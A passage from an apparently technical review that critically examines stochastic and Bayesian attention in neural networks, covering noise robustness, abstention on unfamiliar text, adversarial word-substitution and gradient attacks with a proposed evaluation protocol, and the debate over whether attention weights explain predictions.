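In both studies, random attention barely changes accuracy on clean images but raises it on noisy images, by 1.64 points in the 2020 study and 0.82 in the 2021 study. However, the deterministic baseline scores 2.33 points higher on noisy images in the 2021 study than in the 2020 study, a larger difference than either gain.

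Network depth may explain this, because the 2020 network has six layers that combine the question with the image and the 2021 network has four. The noise level is the same, since both papers give a variance of 5. Neither paper varies depth on its own, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, removing two layers protected the network from noise better than random attention did, and lowered the score on clean images by only 0.21 points. The Bayesian module's gain also shrank from 1.64 points to 0.40 between the two studies.

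Results from Fan and colleagues' other variants make it doubtful that randomness produced the larger gain. Two effectively deterministic lognormal versions, with σ = 10⁻⁹, scored 0.18 and 0.33 points above the deterministic baseline. A Weibull version with a fixed prior and k = 1,000 gained 0.35 points. Only the Weibull version with a prior computed from the keys gained 1.64, and its weights hardly vary either. If that gain is real, it probably comes from the penalty that the prior adds in training.

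The belief network's PAvPU on noisy images is better evidence for its uncertainty estimates. It is 2.14 points above the baseline, while accuracy is only 0.82 points above, so accuracy alone cannot explain the gain. The Bayesian module's accuracy on noisy images, by contrast, rose by more than its PAvPU in both studies. However, removing the upward path's tiny contribution to the Weibull scale also lowered the belief network's PAvPU on noisy images, from 70.43 to 69.02, so the 2.14-point gain may partly reflect variation between training runs.

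The rule for "certain" in these experiments is also questionable. A prediction counts as certain if a t-test over the sampled passes finds a significant difference between the probabilities of the top two answers. Suppose two answers have average probabilities of 0.42 and 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over 20 passes. The difference is highly significant, so the prediction counts as certain even though the top answer's average probability is below 0.5. Running more passes also makes more predictions count as certain without changing the network. The test measures whether the order of the top two answers is stable, and the order can be stable even when the top answer is wrong.

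### Abstaining on unfamiliar text

A network that can detect inputs it is likely to get wrong could decline to answer them. Hossain and colleagues tested UAT-LITE for this ability. Their mildest test trains a model on MNLI and compares its results on genres from the training data with its results on new genres. The new genres seem little harder, if at all, because BERT's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.6% on them and its ECE fell.

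The harder tests use four other datasets. HANS contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool language models. The other two are SNLI and IMDb, a collection of film reviews. In the table, the first figure is the share of inputs on which the model's confidence is at least 0.9, and the second is its accuracy on those inputs.

| Test set | BERT alone | Temperature scaling | UAT-LITE | Both |
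|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 22% / 48% | 6% / 40% | 7% / 45% | 2% / 34% |
| ANLI | 21% / 27% | 5% / 24% | 18% / 26% | 7% / 24% |
| SNLI | 26% / 90% | 6% / 92% | 20% / 91% | 7% / 94% |
| IMDb | 78% / 89% | 60% / 93% | 77% / 89% | 58% / 93% |

Abstention fails with every method on HANS and ANLI. The most confident predictions are less accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time on HANS and a third of the time on ANLI. Raising the confidence threshold lowers accuracy further, and the combined method is right on only 34% of the few HANS pairs it accepts. Abstention works on SNLI and IMDb, but it also worked there for BERT alone. On SNLI, the combined method is 94% accurate and temperature scaling 92%, but these figures are based on fewer than 700 accepted pairs for each method.

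Results at a fixed confidence threshold depend on both how confident a method is in general and how well it ranks its predictions. The average error rate as one drops the least confident predictions step by step depends only on the ranking. By this measure, UAT-LITE was worse than BERT alone on HANS (0.539 against 0.529), SNLI (0.179 against 0.177) and IMDb (0.069 against 0.064), and equal on ANLI. Temperature scaling alone had lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all four datasets. Adding UAT-LITE to temperature scaling lowered ECE further only on HANS, from 22.8 to 19.1 points. Hossain and colleagues call this combination their most reliable configuration, but these results do not support that claim.

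Hossain and colleagues also report an apparent success on HANS. In a typical pair, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", the sentences share most of their words, but the second does not follow from the first. On such pairs, UAT-LITE raised average accuracy from 25% to 38%, and the combination raised it to 43%. They interpret these gains as a sign that uncertainty-weighted attention reduces reliance on shortcuts.

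However, overall accuracy on HANS stayed at 48%. In half of the HANS pairs, the second sentence does follow from the first, so accuracy on those must have fallen from about 71% to 59%, and to 54% with the combination. The network answered "does not follow" more often, whether or not that was right. A network that always gave this answer would score 100% on the pairs that do not follow and 0% on those that do.

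### What noise in training can teach

Zhang and colleagues say their results agree with the intuition that deep stochastic models generalise better. This is plausible because a network trained with noisy attention weights has to give good answers when those weights are slightly off, so it can't depend on their exact values. If a new input disturbs the weights in a similar way, the output should change less.

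This argument applies better to noisy images than to new domains. Noise in the image features changes the keys, and hence the scores, much as random attention does in training. A change of domain alters which words appear and how they relate to the label. If "not" usually signals a contradiction in the training data but not in the target data, attending to it gives the right answer on nearly every noisy draw in training, so the noise does not discourage this shortcut. Noise can act as regularisation and reduce overfitting to the source domain, but identifying which patterns will still hold elsewhere requires data or prior knowledge.

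Pretraining on more varied text improves accuracy on MNLI and HellaSWAG more than the belief network does. RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in its larger corpus and longer pretraining, scores 5.3 points higher on MNLI and 7.2 higher on HellaSWAG with deterministic attention. Adding the belief network to BERT raises its scores on these targets by 0.8 and 1.8 points. Better pretraining doesn't always improve accuracy either, since RoBERTa scores 0.9 points lower than BERT on TwitterPPDB.

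## Testing against adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for a change to the input that causes an error, whereas noisy photographs and unfamiliar topics cause errors by accident. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that random attention makes adversarial changes harder to find, and believe they are the first to show this for large language models. Their evidence is a single experiment on text, which does not establish how much of the gain comes from randomness.

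### Three attacks on ALBERT

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT-base on five GLUE tasks, then ran three attacks on each network with the default settings of the TextAttack software package. All three are black-box attacks, which use the network's outputs but not its parameters. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces words with synonyms. TextBugger misspells or replaces words, and BAE substitutes words that BERT predicts would fit. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, so higher is better.

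| Attack | Attention | MRPC | CoLA | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deterministic | 6.5 | 2.6 | 16.2 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| | Bayesian module | 6.2 | 3.1 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| | Belief network | 6.2 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| TextBugger | Deterministic | 10.6 | 16.8 | 19.9 | 30.1 | 40.1 | 23.5 |
| | Bayesian module | 9.9 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 32.5 | 51.7 | 26.4 |
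| | Belief network | 9.5 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 35.8 | 55.5 | 28.0 |
| BAE | Deterministic | 44.8 | 4.9 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 | 29.6 |
| | Bayesian module | 48.6 | 5.1 | 36.3 | 42.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| | Belief network | 50.4 | 7.1 | 35.9 | 42.8 | 25.7 | 32.4 |

The published average for the Bayesian module under TextFooler is 12.5, but its five scores average 13.7. The published figure matches the module's SST-2 score, so it may be a copying error.

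The belief network resists more attacks than deterministic attention in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It does slightly worse on MRPC under TextFooler and TextBugger, and clearly worse on QQP under BAE, where the share of attacks that fail drops from 48.8% to 42.8%. Much of the average gain comes from film reviews (SST-2). Without SST-2, the gain shrinks from 4.3 to 3.0 points under TextFooler, from 4.5 to 1.7 under TextBugger and from 2.8 to 0.5 under BAE. Even with the belief network, 84% of TextFooler's attacks succeed.

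The CoLA scores are hard to interpret because the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. If TextBugger misspells a word in a correct sentence and the network calls the result ungrammatical, the attack counts as a success even though the network may well be right. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, but they designed it for text classification and entailment.

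### Sampling error and the source of the texts

Zhang and colleagues attacked each model 1,000 times. If each attack used a different text, the difference between two failure rates has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 percentage points. The belief network's gains on SST-2 are then nearly seven standard errors, and its loss on QQP under BAE is 2.7 standard errors. Its average gains are between three and seven standard errors, so the random choice of texts would not explain them.

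The development sets for RTE and MRPC, with 277 and 408 examples, are too small for 1,000 attacks on different texts. Zhang and colleagues do not say where the texts came from. They may have attacked the training data, used some texts more than once, or made fewer attacks on these tasks. If they used 277 texts for RTE, the standard error under TextFooler would be about 3.2 points, more than twice the gain of 1.5. If they used training data, the failure rates would be for texts that the network had already learned to classify, and might be different for new ones.

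Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it for the attacks. Testing one network with a thousand attacks gives a precise estimate of how easily that network is fooled, but a second network trained the same way might be easier or harder to fool.

### Random or average weights during the attack

Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy with a mean pass, but do not say whether they also used one during the attacks. If they did, the attacked network was deterministic, so random connections could have made it harder to fool only through their effect on training.

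If the network instead drew new weights for each query, the noise could disrupt the attack's search. TextFooler first removes words one at a time to find which matter most, then tries synonyms for those. Suppose removing "dull" from a review lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.84, while removing "film" lowers it to 0.89. If noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05, the attack ranks the two words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. An attacker who averages 25 queries per word would get the order wrong only about once in 5,000 comparisons. The default attack does not average queries, so it could fail even against a network that is no more robust.

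Some defences deliberately add randomness to disrupt attacks that rely on many queries. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) presents AdvFooler, which randomizes a network's internal representations, and reports near state-of-the-art robustness on two datasets. This can help when the attacker has a limited number of queries, but averaging over repeated queries should remove much of the benefit.

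If Zhang and colleagues kept Fan and colleagues' original settings, noise in the attention weights is unlikely to explain the Bayesian module's largest gains. In those settings, the weights barely varied on SST-2 (k = 1,000), where the module gained most, with 5.5 to 11.6 points more failed attacks. The weights varied much more on CoLA (k = 10), but the module's scores there changed by at most 0.5 points. The divergence penalty in training or variation between runs seems a more likely cause of the gains.

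### Similar gains without random weights

*Alignment Attention by Matching Key and Query Distributions* (2021) runs the same three attacks on ALBERT-base and reports identical baseline scores. It adds a training penalty that makes the keys and queries in each head follow similar distributions. In one version, a small network learns to tell keys from queries, while the layers that produce them learn to make them harder to tell apart. A second version, which did slightly better, penalises the cost of moving one distribution onto the other. The penalty does not place a distribution on the attention weights, although the paper mentions 20 weight samples in a separate test of the method's uncertainty on visual question answering.

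On average, 15.4% of TextFooler attacks on the second version failed, as did 29.8% of TextBugger attacks and 31.0% of BAE attacks. Its average across all three was 25.4%, the same as the belief network's and higher than ordinary attention's 21.5%. It also avoided the belief network's loss on QQP under BAE, where 49.4% of attacks on the second version failed. A gain of this size is therefore not evidence that random weights are needed.

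Label smoothing can also make attacks fail more often. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) tests it on ALBERT. On a news classification task, label smoothing raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks from 22% to 43% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. On film reviews, the share of failed attacks rose from 5% to 9% under TextFooler but fell from 40% to 35% under BAE.

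The same paper's results are a reason to distrust comparisons between experiments. Its standard ALBERT network resisted 40% of BAE attacks on SST-2, while the one in Zhang and colleagues' table resisted 14%, although both were about 92.5% accurate on unaltered reviews. This 26-point gap presumably comes from differences in the attack settings or the training, and it is more than twice the belief network's gain on that task.

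### Misleading gradients

An attacker with access to the parameters can use gradients instead of trial and error. For images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, but can still use gradients to choose promising substitutions.

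Gradient-based attacks fail if the gradient is zero, very noisy or numerically wrong, even when a small change to the input would fool the network. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients. Random attention can cause it because the gradient from one pass reflects only the weights drawn in that pass. The attacker needs to average gradients over many draws, an approach known as expectation over transformation.

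What the attacker averages also matters. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes the approach as using the expected value of the loss. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction instead. Suppose two sampled passes give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of −log p is proportional to 1/p, so averaging the two losses gives the second pass nine times as much influence as the first, even though the second is already wrong and the attacker needs to change the first. Using the loss of the average probability, 0.5, gives both passes equal influence.

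Feng and colleagues found a related error in the evaluation of a 2021 defence for Bayesian neural networks. The original test computed its gradient from one randomly selected network instead of the average prediction, and used non-standard attack settings. After they corrected both, accuracy under FGSM fell from 44% to 24% at the smaller of two attack sizes, and from 25% to 9% at the larger.

### Repeated attempts

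A randomised network can also give an attacker more than one chance with the same input. If an altered text fools 10% of sampled passes, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A deterministic network produces the same output every time, so repeating a failed attempt doesn't help. If a spam filter is randomised and allows repeat submissions, for example, a sender can submit the same message until it gets through.

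Taking a majority vote over many passes greatly reduces random errors. If each pass has an independent 10% chance of error, a vote over 21 passes would be wrong only about once in a million tries. But the vote takes 21 times as much computation as a single pass, and its result is nearly deterministic, so an attacker can search for a change to the input that causes errors in most passes.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue that defences against attackers who know the network should avoid randomness where possible. They describe a deployment problem that makes randomised defences less secure than deterministic ones. They also give evidence that removing randomness makes defences easier to evaluate without weakening those that are truly robust. If random attention helps mainly through training, one could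 follow this advice by training with random attention weights and predicting with their mean values.

### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks?

The strongest theoretical case for randomness concerns a distribution over a network's parameters. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove that, under ideal conditions, the gradient of the loss, averaged over this distribution, is zero at almost every point where data can occur. These conditions include unlimited data, a very large network and a prior that does not favour any of the networks that fit the data.

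The proof starts from the fact that real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static, not handwritten digits. Networks that perfectly fit all the data agree within this region, so the loss is flat along it and any remaining gradient must point out of it. Carbone and colleagues show that for every network with such a gradient, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. The posterior gives both networks the same probability, so their gradients cancel.

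This result does not rule out adversarial examples, because it applies only to gradients at points in the data region. PGD often starts with a random shift that moves the input out of that region, where the result does not apply. The result also requires the true posterior, although Carbone and colleagues expect approximations to protect well in practice. They reported accuracies of 94% to 97% on handwritten digits under attack.

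Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these results and a 2022 follow-up, and found errors that had weakened the attacks. The code averaged gradients instead of predictions, and very large output scores caused numerical overflow that made many gradients zero. It also applied the softmax twice. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, which distorts the loss the attack is meant to increase. The table gives accuracy in percent on attacked digits before and after the corrections. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that closely approximate the true posterior, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution.

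| Method for the posterior | Attack | Originally reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8 | 0.1 |

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. Under PGD, accuracy on digits was 0.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1% with a comparable deterministic network. They conclude that the theorem, which they do not dispute, doesn't explain how real networks behave.

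The theorem would not apply to random attention even if its conditions held. It relies on averaging over all the networks that fit the data, whose gradients can point in opposite directions and cancel. Samples of random attention weights share one set of parameters and usually stay close to the same mean row, so their gradients should be similar and cancel very little.

Feng and colleagues' results are also relevant to a second possible use of random attention, rejecting inputs when sampled passes disagree. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Random rejection would score 50% if every attack succeeded. Under their strongest attack, which first makes the prediction wrong and then lowers its uncertainty, all three Bayesian methods they tested scored about 20% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,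 meaning they mostly rejected the clean images. On digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% and the other methods scored 18% to 27%. When Gaussian noise of similar size replaced the attack, every method scored about 99% or more on digits.

Some positive results come from attacks that did not target the randomised network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found that a Bayesian network was much more robust than a deterministic one to attacks generated against the deterministic network. Such attacks may exploit weaknesses that the Bayesian network does not share. A fairer control would be another deterministic network trained from different starting parameters, since it may also resist many of these attacks.

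### When randomness can help

Randomness helps more clearly when the possible draws have different weaknesses and the attacker gets only one try. Suppose one altered image fools network A and another fools network B, but none fools both. If the defender always uses A, the attacker always succeeds. If the defender picks a network at random after receiving the image, the attacker succeeds half the time. With 20 tries, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. Random attention helps in this way only to the extent that its draws fail on different inputs, which is less likely when they share all their parameters and have similar attention weights.

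Randomness can also support a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has probability p above one half, no change to the input shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, that length is about 0.32. The guarantee holds because noise makes two nearby inputs hard to distinguish. Feng and colleagues note that guarantees of this general kind cover much smaller changes than standard tests allow.

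Random attention does not provide this guarantee because the values reach the output without added noise. In the running example, an attacker who raises the values from 10, 20 and 40 to 15, 25 and 45 raises the output by exactly 5, whichever attention weights the network draws, so the full change reaches later layers.

### Deterministic attention designed to resist attacks

Another approach is to change the attention calculation so that altered inputs have less effect. *ProTransformer* (2024) starts from the fact that the output of ordinary attention is the number z that minimises

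Σ a_j (v_j − z)²,

where a_j are the attention weights and v_j the values. Squaring the distances gives extreme values a lot of influence. If an attacker changes the third value in the running example from 40 to 140, the output rises from 15 to 25. Using absolute distances instead would give a weighted median, which is 10 both before and after the attack. ProTransformer builds attention layers around robust estimates of this general kind. Drawing random weights with the same mean row would not help here, because the average output would still rise by 10.

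For images, *QUEST* (2026) changes how the layer compares queries and keys. In its tests on a small vision Transformer, QUEST was more robust than standard attention under FGSM, PGD, SPSA (a gradient-free attack) and AutoAttack (an ensemble of four attacks). The paper attributes this to attention that covers the relevant parts of an object more evenly. It also tests QUEST combined with Elliptical attention, an earlier robust design that loses about one point of accuracy on clean images (71.5% against 72.5%). The combination was more robust than Elliptical attention alone and more accurate on clean images.

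*PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention concentrated on a few positions is easier to attack. Suppose the attacker's changes have a limited total size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If one position has all the attention weight, the attacker can use the whole limit there. If 100 positions share the weight equally, the same limit can move the output only a tenth as far. But if each position has its own limit, as in most image tests, the attacker can change every position in the same direction, and in this simple calculation spreading attention evenly offers no protection.

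PatchGuard supports its argument with results from brain scans, where the attack did less damage to scans on which attention was spread more widely. Those scans may also have differed in other ways. By contrast, the alignment method described above resisted more text attacks, although its attention looked sharper than usual in an example from visual question answering. More even attention may therefore improve robustness only in some settings.

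*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) describes a defence for text that masks or weakens attention to selected tokens. The set of candidate tokens changes dynamically. The paper reports improvements of up to 33% over previous methods against widely used attacks. As with the belief network, a convincing test would need an attacker who knows how the defence selects tokens and adapts to it.

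### A minimum test protocol

A test of random attention should separate the effects of training from those of random draws, and use attacks designed for the network's actual prediction method. The following protocol adapts Feng and colleagues' recommendations to attention and text:

1. **Use known, separate test texts.** Attack the same held-out texts with every method, and report how many there are. Give accuracy before and after the attack, with sampling error and results from several training runs. Have people check a sample of altered texts to confirm that the correct label has not changed.
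2. **Cross training with prediction.** Train networks with and without random attention, and test each with both fixed and random weights. If random training helps even with a mean pass, the benefit comes from the parameters. If the gain appears only with random draws, check whether it survives the next two steps.
3. **Average the attacker's queries.** For black-box attacks, repeat each query until the ranking of words is stable. Report the number of queries, and compare methods at several query limits.
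4. **Attack the average prediction.** For gradient attacks, use the loss of the average probability over enough draws. Keep the random weights switched on, fix normalisation layers, and check for a double softmax and zero gradients. If the network still resists, allow larger changes until it fails, and also attack the mean pass and several fixed draws.
5. **Count repeated attempts.** Report the chance of success after one try and after 20. If the network averages several passes per answer, treat the whole average as one try.
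6. **Attack the uncertainty as well.** If the system rejects uncertain inputs, include attacks that seek a wrong answer with low uncertainty, and report how many clean inputs it rejects.
7. **Include deterministic rivals.** Compare with dropout, label smoothing, the alignment penalty and a robust attention layer, and give each the same tuning effort. Also include adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. Feng and colleagues regard it as the only approach whose empirical robustness has stood the test of time.

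## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights are easy to display, so people often use them to explain a network's predictions. If a network processes a hospital record, predicts diabetes and gives the word "insulin" a weight of 0.6, a doctor may conclude that the word led to the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether such conclusions are justified. Their experiments use deterministic attention, and most use networks with a single attention layer, which produces one row of weights for each text.

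### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would indicate an error, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

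The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters when people act on the explanation. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the model's supposed reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that convincing but false reasons may be the worst possible outcome here. They also argue that human judgement can't test faithfulness, since anyone able to recognise the model's real reasons wouldn't need an explanation. Correct labels can't test it either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what caused the error.

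Most tests of faithfulness therefore change part of the model or its input, and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention layer. They reasoned that if its attention weights are faithful, words with high weights should also be important by other measures. They used the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes after deleting the word.

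They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and each measure, for the two classes of each task. The simple network in the last column processes every word separately before attention.

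| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
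| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

The agreement is weak for the LSTM, but τ can be low even when two rankings agree on all the important words. Suppose 10 words in a 100-word review are important. Both rankings place these 10 first, in the same order, and the other 90 in random order. The rankings agree on all 945 pairs that include an important word. The other 4,005 pairs cancel out on average, so the average τ is 945/4,950, or 0.19.

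Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may lower τ, but give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention, usually by more than 0.2. Second, the simple network's attention weights agree well with both. Neither reason is conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out might both measure small effects accurately while the ordering of tiny attention weights is arbitrary. In the simple network, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another factor, so some of the agreement is built in. Jain and Wallace accept that the rankings might agree about the few most important words.

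### Changing the weights after training

Jain and Wallace's other tests kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. In one, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The network gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling changed this output by a median of only 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some in which one word had a very high weight.

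In another test, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no position has weight in both. For example, reversing the weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 gives a JSD of 0.25. The search often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum.

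Jain and Wallace conclude that one can't say the network made a prediction because it attended to particular words if attending to quite different words would have led to the same prediction. The main exception was the positive class of the diabetes task, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention weight away from them changed the prediction.

Attention weights can matter to accuracy even when the median change per text is small. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, shuffled the attention weights of similar networks and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a network's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. F1 fell by 5 points on SST, 13 on IMDb and 22 on the anaemia task. On the diabetes task, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to zero.

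### Testing whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that these altered weights don't come from any model. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with its other layers, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. The network reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to one number, so one would expect many different weightings to produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

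Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the network with the same attention weight on every word. If accuracy barely changes, the task doesn't need attention and is of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, so they dropped both tasks. This affects Jain and Wallace's case, since the lowest correlations in their table come from 20 Newsgroups.

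Next, they trained the network eight times from different random starting parameters to find out how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely, so it is less remarkable that a deliberate search can find very different weights there. This variation may mean that the networks learned different ways to reach the same answer, or that they work in the same way and spread their weights arbitrarily.

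The third test gives a fixed set of attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and then trains that network on the task. If the LSTM's weights identify useful words, they should help. The fourth trains an adversary, a complete network that copies the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. It minimises

difference in predictions − λ × divergence between attention weights,

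where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to find one set of parameters that works for every text. The table gives F1, and its last row uses weights from adversaries trained with λ = 0.001.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
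| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performs better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself. On SST and IMDb, it performs worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. The weights of a normally trained network therefore contain information about which words predict the label.

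But this result doesn't show that the attention weights are faithful. The test scores predictions against correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg rule out for this purpose. The LSTM also computes its weights from the whole text, so they can carry information that the simple network could not find by itself. In "not a good film", for example, the LSTM might put most of its weight on "not" after reading the whole phrase. The simple network would then do well regardless of how the LSTM's later layers used that word.

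The adversaries support Jain and Wallace to some extent. On IMDb, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original network's. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Two complete networks can therefore give nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that weights were easy to manipulate on most tasks, though considerably less easy than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. When they trained networks to copy the predictions with no pressure on the weights (λ = 0), the average JSD was only 0.04 to 0.10. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a network trained to copy another's mistakes will tend to use similar patterns in the data, so this similarity may be partly a result of the test's design.

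In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter refute the argument that attention can't explain a prediction if someone can change a trained network's attention weights without changing its output. They don't refute the correlation results, which they call convincing. They also concede that alternative weights exist, and caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

### Removing inputs until the decision changes

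In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter most to the decision. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the remaining layers again. For the running row of weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with values 10, 20 and 40, setting the first weight to zero changes the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling, and the attention output rises from 15 to about 27.

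The networks sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings. Removing the input with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it did not change the decision. This may be because the evidence is repeated. If four sentences of a question are about football, the topic is still "sports" after one is removed.

They therefore removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed, and compared several orders of removal. If attention identifies the inputs responsible for a decision, removing those with the largest weights first should change it quickly. This order usually required fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering the inputs by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder (the layers that process the text before attention), the number of texts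 on which the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order was at least 1.6 times the number on which it required more. In some networks, the decision changed only after most of the words were removed.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient often did slightly better still. This product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the weight went to zero. If a weight is 0.2 and the gradient is 1.5, removing that input should lower the output by about 0.3. The product therefore has a built-in advantage in this test. The comparison is still fair to attention, because an explanation of what a decision depends on should predict the effect of removing those inputs.

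### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

An attention layer averages vectors from an encoder rather than the words themselves, and each vector may contain information from the whole text. In "the film was a complete waste of time", a bidirectional LSTM's backward pass processes "waste" before it reaches "film", so the vector for "film" can contain information about "waste". A high weight on "film" may therefore pass on that information.

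Serrano and Smith tested this by varying the encoder. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its near neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights were generally at least as good a guide as gradients. But networks that attended directly to words were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate without a recurrent encoder. The attention weights in Jain and Wallace's simple network also agreed better with other measures.

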